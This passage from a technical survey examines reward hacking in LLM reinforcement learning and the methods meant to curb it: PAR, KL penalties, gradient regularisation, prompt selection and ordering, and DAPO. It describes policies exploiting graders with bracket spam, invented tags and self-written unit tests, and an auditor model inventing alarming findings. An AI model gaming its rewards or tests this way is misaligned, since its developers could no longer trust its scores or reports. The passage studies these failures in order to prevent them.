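With the raw score, the gain would be 1 in every row. The KL penalty's coefficient in these experiments was 0.005, so a gain of one raw point offsets the penalty on up to 200 units of KL divergence. Under PAR, the first point offsets the penalty on 46 units and the seventh on only 0.3, so the same penalty restrains the policy more as its score rises.

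Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B on two sets of dialogues, UltraFeedback-Binarized (about 33,000 training examples) and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (about 43,000). Their reward models agreed with the recorded preference in about 70% of test pairs. The table gives results for Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback after one epoch of PPO. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged each policy's answers against those of the model before RL on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions.

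| Method | Change to the reward or reward model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | none | 0.4 |
| WARM | averages the weights of five reward models | 63.2 |
| ODIN | scores length separately and ignores that score in RL | 0.0 |
| Reg | penalises large scores when training the reward model | 0.0 |
| Meanstd | subtracts the running mean, divides by the running standard deviation | 0.1 |
| Clip | limits the score to one standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0.0 |
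| Minmax | rescales by the running minimum and maximum | 70.9 |
| LSC | takes $\log \sigma$ of the lead over the 85th percentile of reference scores | 53.8 |
| PAR | averages $\sigma$ of the lead over reference scores | 75.4 |

Plain PPO severely degraded the model's answers. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, the model wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens". ODIN was meant to stop the policy from gaining reward by writing longer answers, but the policy trained with it wrote the longest answers of any method, about four times as long as the starting model's.

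Clip's failure shows that a moving bound may not be enough, because Clip's limits follow the running mean and could rise along with the scores. A fixed cap of 5.0 did reduce hacking in a separate run. So did a tenfold increase in the KL penalty, but PAR had a higher win rate than that run at a similar proxy score. The table compares final checkpoints, so its win rates measure how well each method holds up over a full epoch more than how good its best model was. A developer who stopped plain PPO before the collapse would have kept a usable model.

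In the runs with plain PPO, Meanstd, Clip and LSC, hacking appeared when the proxy score reached about 6. Minmax and PAR stayed below that level for the whole epoch. When training continued for a second epoch, the win rates of Minmax and WARM fell while PAR's stayed high. For the shaping methods, the reward model's predicted preference agreed with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts at first, but the win rate dropped suddenly once the predicted preference passed 0.8. That corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points, where the sigmoid is still 64% as steep as at its centre, so PAR weakens the incentive to raise the proxy score further but doesn't remove it.

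Runs with other curves support the second principle. The sigmoid and the similar tanh function both worked better when applied to a response's lead over a reference response than to its raw score. A curve that rose slowly and then levelled off abruptly gave lower win rates at first and led to hacking later. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten, so little extra generation is needed, but using none was much worse.

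The theory behind PAR is weaker than the experiments. Fu and colleagues prove that the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. They trained with $\gamma = 1$, which makes this bound infinite. They also prove that the sigmoid minimises the variance of the gradient, but only in comparison with noisier rewards that have the same average, so the proof gives no reason to prefer the sigmoid to tanh.

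GRPO also undoes much of the shrinkage, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose three responses lead the reference by 5, 6 and 7 points. Their PAR rewards are almost equal, at 0.9933, 0.9975 and 0.9991, but their advantages are −1.37, +0.36 and +1.00, compared with −1.22, 0 and +1.22 for the raw scores. When Fu and colleagues trained with GRPO, PAR was only slightly better than the raw score. They judged that neither reward was hacked, because the proxy score fell together with the win rate late in training. GRPO doesn't prevent reward hacking in general, since policies trained with it did hack the process reward models of the previous section.

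### What a KL penalty buys and costs

The alternative is to leave the reward alone and limit the policy's drift. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Strange text that the reference model would almost never write therefore needs a very high score to become likely. So does a good answer of a new kind, which is why the penalty can slow learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that in their setup the penalty gave no benefit beyond that of early stopping, because the gold score for a given amount of drift was the same with or without it. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

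In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show both the benefit and the drawback. They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a variant of GRPO. In some runs a rule checked the answer. In others a 1.5B language model, which saw the correct answer, rated the solution from 1 to 5. Both kinds of run also rewarded correct formatting. The table shows accuracy on test problems, in per cent.

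| | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When the judge provided the reward, the KL penalty prevented the 1.5B policy from losing nearly all its accuracy. Without the penalty, the 0.5B policy got undeservedly high scores from the judge by using excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. When the rule provided the reward instead, the same penalty lowered the 0.5B policy's accuracy by eight points.

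### Favouring flat regions

The last row of the table is the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose instead of a KL penalty. If two responses are nearly the same, their true quality should be nearly the same too. When the reward model gives them very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy that exploits such an error sits on a narrow peak, where a small change in its weights would lower the reward sharply. On a broad plateau, errors of this kind are less likely, so training should favour plateaus. Gradient regularisation does this by subtracting the squared length of the gradient from the objective:

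$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \lambda \left\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\right\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Calculating the exact gradient of the second term would be expensive, so they approximate it. The program first computes the gradient $g_1$ of the training loss, shifts the weights by a small multiple $\varepsilon g_1$, and computes the gradient $g_2$ there. It then restores the weights and updates them using

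$$g_1 + \lambda\,\frac{g_2 - g_1}{\varepsilon}.$$

The second term is large where the slope changes quickly. Both gradients use the same rollouts, so the method needs no extra generation. In runs on the MATH problems, generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds on average and the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, so the total time per step rose by about 1%.

The mathematical argument assumes that responses vary continuously and that true quality changes gradually between similar ones. But text is discrete, and changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that their method might encourage hacking if the reward is wrong in a flat region. A reward model that overrates every long answer by a similar amount could have such a region. They didn't observe this problem. In their runs with a judge, the length of the gradient rose as the policy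 began to hack.

A second experiment gave indirect support. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8B reward model as the gold standard. At regular intervals, usually every 200 steps, they replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. These resets raised the share of summaries that beat a human-written one from 62.2% to 78.1% for the 1B Pythia model and from 68.5% to 76.4% for the 2.8B Pythia model. The share rose from 54.1% to 70.2% for the 0.5B Qwen model but fell from 82.5% to 82.0% for the 1.5B Qwen model.

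In the experiments, no fixed penalty matched the resets, and neither did a gradually reduced one. In theory, resets are equivalent to a weaker penalty if each stage reaches its best policy. Each stage then multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{R/\beta}$, so $k$ stages with strength $\beta$ lead to the same policy as one stage with strength $\beta/k$. Within each stage of the experiments, the gradient shrank after the reward had levelled off, and so did the reward model's errors on the current responses. Resets therefore seem to help by giving the policy time to settle on a plateau before it moves on. This makes training longer, because it has to continue after the reward stops improving.

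Gradient regularisation does not require this wait. On AlpacaFarm, another general instruction set, it gave a 3B model a win rate of 59.2% against reference answers, compared with 52.8% for the KL penalty, 49.2% for resets and 44.2% for training without a penalty. The researchers also repeated the whole pipeline three times for a 1.5B model, including reward model training. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, although repetitions of the same method differed by more than ten points. It also reached its chosen checkpoint sooner, after 22, 9 and 17 minutes, compared with 30, 41 and 20 for the KL penalty. Resets did best in the repetition with the most accurate reward model.

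The comparison on GSM8K is less even. The researchers didn't tune the strength of either the KL penalty or the gradient regularisation there, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and used the higher one, while the KL runs used the lower. Their main comparisons also leave out sigmoid-shaped rewards, so it is unclear whether PAR or gradient regularisation better prevents reward hacking with the same reward model. A developer could use both, since PAR changes the reward and gradient regularisation changes the update.

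### Trusting some advantages more than others

A method from April 2026 restrains individual rollouts instead of the whole policy. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate for each response how far the final layer of the reward model would have to change before the sign of its advantage flipped:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar{h}\|}.$$

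$A_j$ is the advantage, $h_j$ is the list of numbers that the reward model's last layer receives for response $j$, and $\bar{h}$ is the average of these lists over the group. The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a response with $\Delta_j = 2$ keeps 75% of its advantage, while a response with $\Delta_j = 0.25$ has its advantage multiplied by −1, which reverses the update. An unusual response can therefore lose its influence even if its score is high.

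On the Reddit summaries, SignCert-PO raised the win rate of the 1B Pythia model from 21.0% to 60.0% while adding almost no time per step. On the 1.5B Qwen model it reached 66.0%, slightly below the 66.9% of ordinary training and well below the 78.3% of BSPO, a rival method that changes how the reward model is trained. The gain on Pythia depends on a weak baseline. Ono and colleagues set the baseline's KL penalty to 0.01, whereas Ackermann and colleagues had reached 62.2% with a KL penalty alone, on the same task and model size, after trying strengths from 0.03 to 0.08. The two setups aren't identical, but a stronger penalty might have recovered much of the difference. SignCert-PO also still needed the penalty, since at a strength of 0.001 true quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

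Ono and colleagues used the gold reward model to choose the settings for every method. A developer who trains on real human preferences has no gold model and would need new human ratings to tune the same settings.

### A judge that compares instead of scoring

The reward can also come from a general language model instructed to judge. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Anthropic, 2026), Rosu and Wang used this approach to train an auditor, a model that questions another model to uncover hidden or unwanted behaviour. They trained Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and first tried two pointwise rewards, which grade each investigation separately. One scored how concerning the findings were, using a scale from Anthropic's auditing tool Petri. The other was a binary reward on target models with a hidden behaviour planted in their instructions.

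The auditor hacked both the concerningness score and the binary reward, learning to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang sorted 81,000 transcripts by strategy and found that the auditor trained with the concerningness score often pressed its target for a confession or failed outright, while the one trained with the binary reward had become aggressive and manipulative. The binary reward was already bounded, so a cap would not have helped.

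The researchers then had the judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. PAR estimates such a preference from two separate scores, whereas a pairwise judge reads both texts. In the best configuration, half of each batch consisted of calibration cases. These targets had no planted behaviour, so an auditor that always reported a problem would be wrong on all of them.

Over three epochs, this auditor's score for audit quality rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for Opus 4.6, a larger Anthropic model. Its score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. The realism score for its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, compared with 13.1 for Opus 4.6, although no reward directly targeted realism. In the transcripts, the auditor ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the target's responses. Pairwise comparison was more robust than the pointwise rewards,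 but Rosu and Wang found that it still needed the calibration cases to keep false alarms rare.

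## Choosing prompts and verifiers: a ByteDance chat-training study

The methods in the previous section change how a preference score becomes a reward, or how the policy changes in response. A developer can also choose which prompts to train on and give each one the most reliable grader available. Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance did both in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They used PPO to train two chat models, with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters, on a mixture of coding, mathematics, instruction following, creative writing and other tasks.

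The researchers began with one million prompts and collected five million more, mostly from open sources. Training the smaller model on all six million gave an overall test score of 37.7, the same as training on the original million. The score peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined. On many prompts, the policy had learned to include certain syntactic patterns that raised its reward without improving the answer.

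### Three ways to grade a response

The reward came from a different source for each type of task.

| Tasks | Grader | Standard of comparison | Test scores on these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A program that runs the code | Unit tests | Rose throughout training |
| Mathematics and logic | Generative reward model | A known correct answer | Rose until about step 2,800 |
| Creative writing, role-play and other open-ended tasks | Generative reward model | The best of several answers from the model before RL | Rose until about step 2,100, then fell |

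The generative reward model is a language model that compares the policy's response with a reference answer and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. Open-ended tasks have no correct answer to serve as the reference, so the model from before RL writes several answers and a Bradley–Terry reward model picks the best. Bias in the Bradley–Terry model can therefore affect the reference.

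Shen and colleagues rank the three sources in the order of the table, with unit tests the most resistant to hacking. They measure resistance by how long the test scores kept rising. This measure is indirect because each source graded different tasks, and coding may have had more room for improvement. The researchers also mention overfitting as a possible reason for the late decline. They describe the mathematics scores inconsistently, as rising and then falling during the first run in one passage and as rising throughout in another.

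A fairer test would compare different graders on the same task. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs on school-level word problems, a rule that checked the answer was far less prone to reward hacking than a language model that judged solutions while seeing the correct answer. This supports the top of the ranking, at least when the judge is a small model.

### Keeping the lowest-scoring prompts

To find out why five million extra prompts had not helped, Shen and colleagues looked at the rewards. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, meaning that the reward model rated the policy's response above the reference. This was implausible because a response to a mathematics problem can hardly be more correct than a correct reference, and because the researchers had found that RL made their models only about as good as picking the best of five answers from the model before RL. They read the high-scoring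 responses and found that many were worse than the references, and that hacks became more frequent and more severe as the score rose.

Their selection method, Pre-PPO, takes place before the main training run:

1. The generative reward model scores a response to each new prompt against its reference.
2. A program normalises the scores within each domain. If mathematics typically scored 0.55 and creative writing 0.80, for example, a single cutoff would keep mostly mathematics.
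3. The program keeps the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and adds them to the original million.

This selection kept about 500,000 new prompts, or 600,000 if the initial pool was six million, as the paper says elsewhere. The researchers selected prompts using only the smaller model and reused them for the larger one.

The reasoning is that a low score leaves the policy something to learn and suggests that its current exploits don't work on that prompt. But the prompts are selected once, while the policy keeps changing, so an exploit that appears later could still work on them. A low score can also mean that the reference is wrong and the reward model has penalized a correct response. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance's report on a later reasoning model, describes having human experts check for such errors when strong models consistently agreed on an answer that differed from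 the reference, or needed very little reasoning to reach theirs.

Pre-PPO also differs from filtering for useful signal, because a prompt can have widely varying rewards and still be easy to hack.

### Why coding comes first

The second change was to train the policy on coding prompts first, then gradually add mathematics prompts, and finally use the full mixture. Coding came before mathematics because Shen and colleagues considered unit tests harder to exploit than a language model's comparison with a known answer. The open-ended tasks came last so that the policy could reach its best performance on them before hacking started. This order shortens the time the policy spends optimising against the weakest grader, but it doesn't make that grader harder to exploit.

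Another reason the researchers give is that some graders can detect smaller differences than others. They measured the difference between two responses by edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other. Unit tests and comparisons with known answers often gave very different scores to responses only a few edits apart, since one wrong symbol can break a program. Comparisons without a known answer gave clearly different scores only when the texts differed a lot. Shen and colleagues think a policy that learns these coarse differences early loses diversity and later has trouble learning fine ones. They didn't test this by ordering prompts by edit distance, which would have taken a lot of computation.

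### Gains, effort and coverage

The baseline was PPO on the original million prompts. For both methods, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and, from those up to step 4,000, chose the one that scored best on their first test set. The second test set shares some questions with the first but adds harder ones.

| Model and test | Baseline | Selection and ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 25B, first test set | 37.7 | 38.8 |
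| 25B, second test set | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| 150B, first test set | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| 150B, second test set | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| 150B, human ratings | 64.4 | 67.6 |

The gains were small but consistent. The improvement in human ratings had a p-value of 0.01, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the methods were equally good. Science and mathematics was the only category with a statistically significant gain in human ratings, from 76.7 to 80.6. Annotators noticed that the new model had more trouble displaying code properly.

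Most of the improvement on the larger model came from prompt selection, which alone raised the score on the second test set from 34.0 to 35.1. Adding the new order raised it to 35.4. The order mattered more for coding, where the score rose from 48.5 to 49.5 with selection and to 50.7 with both. On the smaller model, the run that began with coding passed the baseline's best coding score within 1,000 steps. Part of this speed-up is to be expected, since that run spent more of its early steps on coding.

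Shen and colleagues don't report GPU-hours, so the net compute saving is unknown. Selection doesn't reduce the compute needed for each training step, and it adds some of its own, because one model has to answer millions of prompts and another has to judge the answers. The developers avoided repeating this work at 150 billion parameters by reusing the smaller model's selection. With selection, however, the smaller model kept improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the baseline levelled off.

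Selecting prompts this way discarded about 4.5 million of them, which reduced coverage. Normalising within domains keeps whole subjects from disappearing, but not the easier material within each one. On the first test set, the smaller model lost 0.6 points in language processing tasks and 0.9 in understanding context. Both scores rose slightly on the second test set, so there is no clear sign of lasting damage.

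### Less hacking or better data?

The timing of the gains fits the hacking explanation. Selection made little difference for the first 2,000 steps, then began to improve results at about the point where scores on open-ended tasks started to fall in the ranking of graders. Overall performance dropped noticeably when the researchers raised the share of new prompts they kept from 10% to 20% or 50%, which admitted prompts with higher scores.

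These results could also come from better data in general. A policy learns more from hard prompts than from ones it already handles well, even with a perfect grader. Shen and colleagues didn't count hacks in the final models. They also didn't train on a random 10% of the new prompts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing low-scoring prompts and how much from adding half a million new prompts to the original million.

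In one ablation, the researchers put back the mathematics and logic prompts that the selection had removed, and overall performance improved marginally. High-scoring prompts were therefore not harmful when the reward model had a correct answer to compare with, which suggests that the damage came from open-ended prompts, where the grader was weakest. This fits both the hacking explanation and the researchers' theory about coarse differences. The result also suggests that the filter was too strict for mathematics, and that developers could apply it only to tasks without a known answer.

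### Later tests of prompt selection

ByteDance used a related filter to train the reasoning model in *Seed1.5-Thinking*. For open-ended tasks, the developers removed prompts whose reward had risen by more than a set amount during an earlier model's RL run. They believed these prompts were too simple or already common in the data, and found that optimising too hard on them made the policy stop exploring. A large rise is arguably a better warning sign than a high score, because it shows how training changed the reward on that prompt. The developers also removed prompts whose sampled responses all received similar scores. They don't report how much either filter contributed.

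The same team replaced its math answer checker with one that reasons before giving a verdict, partly to make hacking harder. On 456 cases that had been difficult for the old checker, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 99.3%. The gap would be smaller on ordinary answers, and the new checker used far more computation.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tests a different selection rule and includes the random control that the ByteDance study lacks. At each step, the model trained on the eight of 24 candidate prompts whose predicted success rates were closest to one half. This improved results for two of six models. For those two, choosing eight of the 24 at random did no better than ordinary GRPO, so the gain came from the choice of prompts. The study is about how well the models learned, and it shows that selection can help for reasons unrelated to hacking.

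An Amazon study suggests that difficult prompts are not always the better choice. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, the last of which used a learned preference score. They tried prompts from HelpSteer3, a dataset with varied and complex instructions, but the reward model couldn't score the responses reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, so they chose simpler conversational prompts instead. A low score on a hard prompt may therefore reflect the limits of the reward model as well as those of the policy.

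### Later tests of task order

Chang and colleagues also ordered their training stages by how easily the policy could game the reward, with mathematics and coding early and the preference score last. They made an exception for instruction following, which came before tool use despite using a language model as judge, because the policy already followed instructions fairly well and the judge left little room for gaming. The final stage raised the win rate on creative writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%, while the monitored mathematics and instruction-following scores changed by at most 1.3 points. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the order doesn't protect earlier gains, since each later stage changes the same weights. They didn't train a second model in the reverse order for comparison.

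A similar order can help for reasons other than preventing hacking. In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model on coding, then mathematics, then factual questions and finally creative writing. They chose this order by measuring how much training on each task harmed the others. It gave averages of 35.4% on coding and 52.2% on factual questions, compared with 32.1% and 48.8% when all the tasks were mixed from the start. They attribute the gain to less forgetting. Creative writing increased the model's entropy on every task, which could hurt any task trained after it.

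In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) give the most direct evidence that the order of prompts affects hacking. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with known loopholes and labelled each rollout as correct, hacking or other. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. They used a few completed runs to build a simulator that predicts how reinforcing a hack on one prompt changes behaviour on the others. With the simulator, they picked four promising orders and tested them in real training runs.

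Hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four simpler ones, including a random order. Accuracy before the onset, counting only honest solutions, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. All eight orders used the same problems, so better data can't explain the delay. The simulator also identified prompts where a reinforced hack was especially likely to spread. These weren't simply the prompts with the most hacks. Models that hacked more often before training also didn't always reach the onset sooner.

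Starting with easy problems, a common choice for efficient training, led to hacking earlier than many of the alternatives did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when the policy has already found a hack and produces few honest solutions to compete with it. The group of eight rollouts in the first section shows the same effect. The loophole in these environments works on hard problems as well as easy ones. The safety of putting coding first also depends on the tests, and here the policy could earn full reward by writing its own. Even the better orders only delayed hacking, so a developer would still have to detect it and stop the run in time.

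## DAPO: faster reasoning training with rule-based rewards

The ByteDance chat study had to keep its weakest grader because rules can't grade creative writing. For mathematics and coding, developers can leave out learned graders. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with R1-Zero, the first of the two reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1*. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran code against test cases, and a second check confirmed that the reasoning was between the required tags. Both checks had equal weight. DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning, for answers or for steps, because its developers had seen policies hack such models in large-scale RL. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours.

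The second model, R1, also had to be helpful in ordinary conversation, so its last RL stage included learned preference rewards. DeepSeek added them only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training on them could lead to the reward hacking it was trying to avoid. It documents a case in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell.

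Other teams had trouble reproducing DeepSeek's results. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model with plain GRPO and reached only 30% on AIME 2024, whereas DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model. With four changes to GRPO, the team reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. It published the code and data in March 2025. Both teams used 512 responses per update, so DAPO's updates used half as many responses in total. But DAPO also generated responses that it discarded, so the reduction in computation was smaller.

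### The reward and the missing KL penalty

A response earns 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and −1 otherwise. Checking makes fewer mistakes when answers are easy to compare, so Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the problems so that every answer was an integer. For example, one problem had the answer $11-2\sqrt{6}$. The new version states that the answer has the form $k-m\sqrt{n}$ and asks for $k+m+n$, which is 19. The resulting set has 17,000 problems.

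Yu and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty, since a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its initial version. They needed the penalty less because their reward came from comparing integers, so strange text couldn't get an inflated score as it can from a learned preference model. DeepSeek had kept a weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model every 400 steps.

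Dropping the KL penalty can be harmful. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes GRPO runs with a small KL coefficient in which the model learned to earn a positive reward with very short answers, sometimes with no reasoning. Giving the format reward more weight countered this.

### Four changes to GRPO

Three of the changes appear in the objective, which is the average over prompts of

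$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} L_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\hat{A}_i\right), \qquad 0 < n_{\text{correct}} < G.$$

The advantage is the same as in GRPO, and $n_{\text{correct}}$ is the number of correct responses in the group. DAPO uses different clipping limits, excludes some groups through the condition on the right, and divides the sum over tokens by a different number. Its fourth change is to the reward for very long responses.

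**A higher upper clipping limit.** In the team's first runs, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. In this problem, called entropy collapse, the policy settles on a few phrasings early and stops trying others, so it no longer finds better solutions. Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to update clipping. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise freely because its limit of 1.08 is above 1. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. The team therefore raised the upper limit, $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, to 0.28, and entropy stayed higher. They left the lower limit, $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$, at 0.2 because a larger value would let the update push the probabilities of unlikely tokens down to zero.

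**Dynamic sampling.** Groups whose 16 responses are all right or all wrong give no training signal. The number of prompts with only correct responses grew throughout training, so fewer and fewer prompts contributed to each update. DAPO discards both kinds of group and draws new prompts until it has 512 with a mix of right and wrong responses.

DAPO uses a **token-level loss**, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group so that every token has equal weight. GRPO instead averages over the tokens in each response and then over the responses, so each response has the same total weight. If a group has one response of 100 tokens and another of 1,000, each token of the short response counts ten times as much. Long, repetitive gibberish is therefore penalized little per token under GRPO, and Yu and colleagues saw response length and entropy grow unhealthily.

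**Overlong responses.** The program cuts off a response when it reaches the maximum length. By default the response then counts as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. The team first tried overlong filtering, which leaves these responses out of the update. They then added a gradual penalty to the correctness reward:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L \le 16{,}384 \\ (16{,}384 - L)/4{,}096 & \text{if } 16{,}384 < L \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & \text{if } L > 20{,}480. \end{cases}$$

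A correct response of 18,432 tokens earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The penalty never exceeds 1, so a long correct response earns at least 0, which is still more than the −1 for a short wrong one. The policy can still gain reward by giving shorter, less accurate answers. A correct answer is worth 2 more than a wrong one before the penalty, so avoiding the full penalty can make up for a drop of as much as 50 percentage points in the chance of being correct.

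Yu and colleagues added the techniques one at a time:

| Training method | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + higher upper limit | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + token-level loss | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

Each row includes all the changes above it, so the gains might differ if the changes were added in another order. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not from training. The gains of one or two points are therefore uncertain. They valued the token-level loss mainly because it made training more stable.

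### What dynamic sampling costs

If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains both correct and incorrect ones is $1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$. Almost every group is mixed at $p = 0.5$, but only about 15% are at $p = 0.01$, so the program must generate nearly seven groups on average to keep one.

In DAPO's own runs, Yu and colleagues found that the extra responses hardly affected total training time, because their system waited for the longest response in each batch anyway and the model needed fewer steps. But *MR-IQA-2* (2026), on a model that rates image quality, reports that resampling required 1.87 times as many rollouts and raised the time per epoch from 0.81 to 1.13 hours. Under plain GRPO, about 16% of groups had been unanimous. Resampling improved the results slightly, but the developers went back to GRPO because the extra time would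 have been impractical on larger models.

When rewards are very sparse, resampling may almost never end. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a model learned to classify unsafe requests, but its reward was often zero for a whole group. A variant of DAPO repeatedly rejected entire batches until it reached its generation limit and stopped early, though its average score was still competitive. *ReToolSQL* (2026) avoids endless resampling by generating responses for 12 times as many prompts as it needs, all at once. If too few groups are mixed, it leaves the remaining places in the batch empty.

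### What the four changes do about hacking

DAPO's integer answers offered few ways to cheat, and Yu and colleagues do not report how many hacks occurred. The analysis below is based on the formulas, not on experiments, and assumes a task with a loophole, such as a coding problem where the policy can fool the tests.

Update clipping limits the speed of learning but not its direction, as calculated in the first section. The table extends that calculation to DAPO's limits and to penalised tokens. It again assumes one update per batch, which moves a token's probability exactly to the limit. Real updates can stop short of the limit or overshoot it.

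| Clipping limits | Batches for a rewarded token to rise from 1% to over 50% | Batches for a penalised token to fall from 50% to below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 22 | 18 |
| 0.8 and 1.28 (DAPO) | 16 | 18 |

If the token begins a cheat, the higher limit lets the cheat take over in 16 batches instead of 22. It speeds up the spread of a rare honest solution just as much. Equal limits on both sides would let the policy unlearn a cheat somewhat faster than it learned it, but DAPO's limits make unlearning slower than learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) supports the general point with a mathematical analysis of GRPO under a verifier that makes mistakes. It shows that clipping doesn't change the main trend in the probability of bad responses when steps are small compared with the clipping limits.

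Dynamic sampling normally drops a task that no rollout solves, but it keeps the task if a single rollout cheats successfully. A single success in a group of $G$ rollouts has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for the eight rollouts in the first section and 3.87 for DAPO's groups of 16. If the policy can't solve a task honestly but cheats in 1% of its attempts, dynamic sampling will keep about 15% of the task's groups, and nearly all of those contain exactly one cheat.

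Refilling the batch also increases the number of such groups in each update. Suppose that of 100 prompts, 80 give unanimous groups, 15 give groups mixed because of honest solutions, and 5 give groups mixed only because of a cheat. Plain GRPO would train on the 15 honest groups and the 5 with a cheat. Dynamic sampling would fill the batch with about 75 honest groups and 25 with a cheat. The ratio is the same, but the policy learns both honest solutions and cheats faster per update. Once the policy cheats in every rollout for a task, the filter drops that task as if it were solved.

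DAPO's filter counts the correct answers in each group, but some later programs instead check whether the rewards in a group vary. In *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a study of robot control, researchers added a random number to each reward, and this second kind of filter then kept most groups in which every attempt had succeeded or every attempt had failed. A length penalty could have a similar effect on tasks where every attempt fails.

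DAPO's token-level loss reinforces short cheats less than GRPO's loss does. GRPO gives a large weight to each token of a short answer, such as a few lines that print the expected output, while DAPO weights all tokens equally. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* attributes the very short answers in its GRPO runs to the larger weight on short answers' tokens, and credits the token-level loss with mitigating them. If a cheat is longer than the honest attempts, DAPO reinforces it more than GRPO does.

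Both ways of handling overlong responses could make hacking slightly worse. With the length penalty, an honest solution of 20,480 tokens earns 0, while a short response that cheats earns 1. With overlong filtering, the model can avoid a penalty on an attempt that would probably fail by exceeding the length limit.

None of the four changes distinguishes reward earned by cheating from reward earned by solving the problem. DAPO's protection against cheating came from its reward and its data. Even with these, Yu and colleagues found that the final training reward often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out problems, which they attributed to overfitting.

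### When the techniques help

Liu, Liu and colleagues tested several of these techniques separately in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (August 2025). They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 mathematics problems and measured accuracy on six benchmarks. They used both base models, trained only to predict text, and aligned models, which had already received further training.

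| Technique | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Higher upper limit | Aligned models | Base models, where it sometimes did harm |
| Token-level loss | Base models | Aligned models, where averaging by response usually did better |
| Overlong filtering | Maximum length of 8,000 tokens | Maximum length of 20,000 tokens |
| Dividing by the standard deviation | No clear benefit on hard problems | Easy problems, where it destabilised training |

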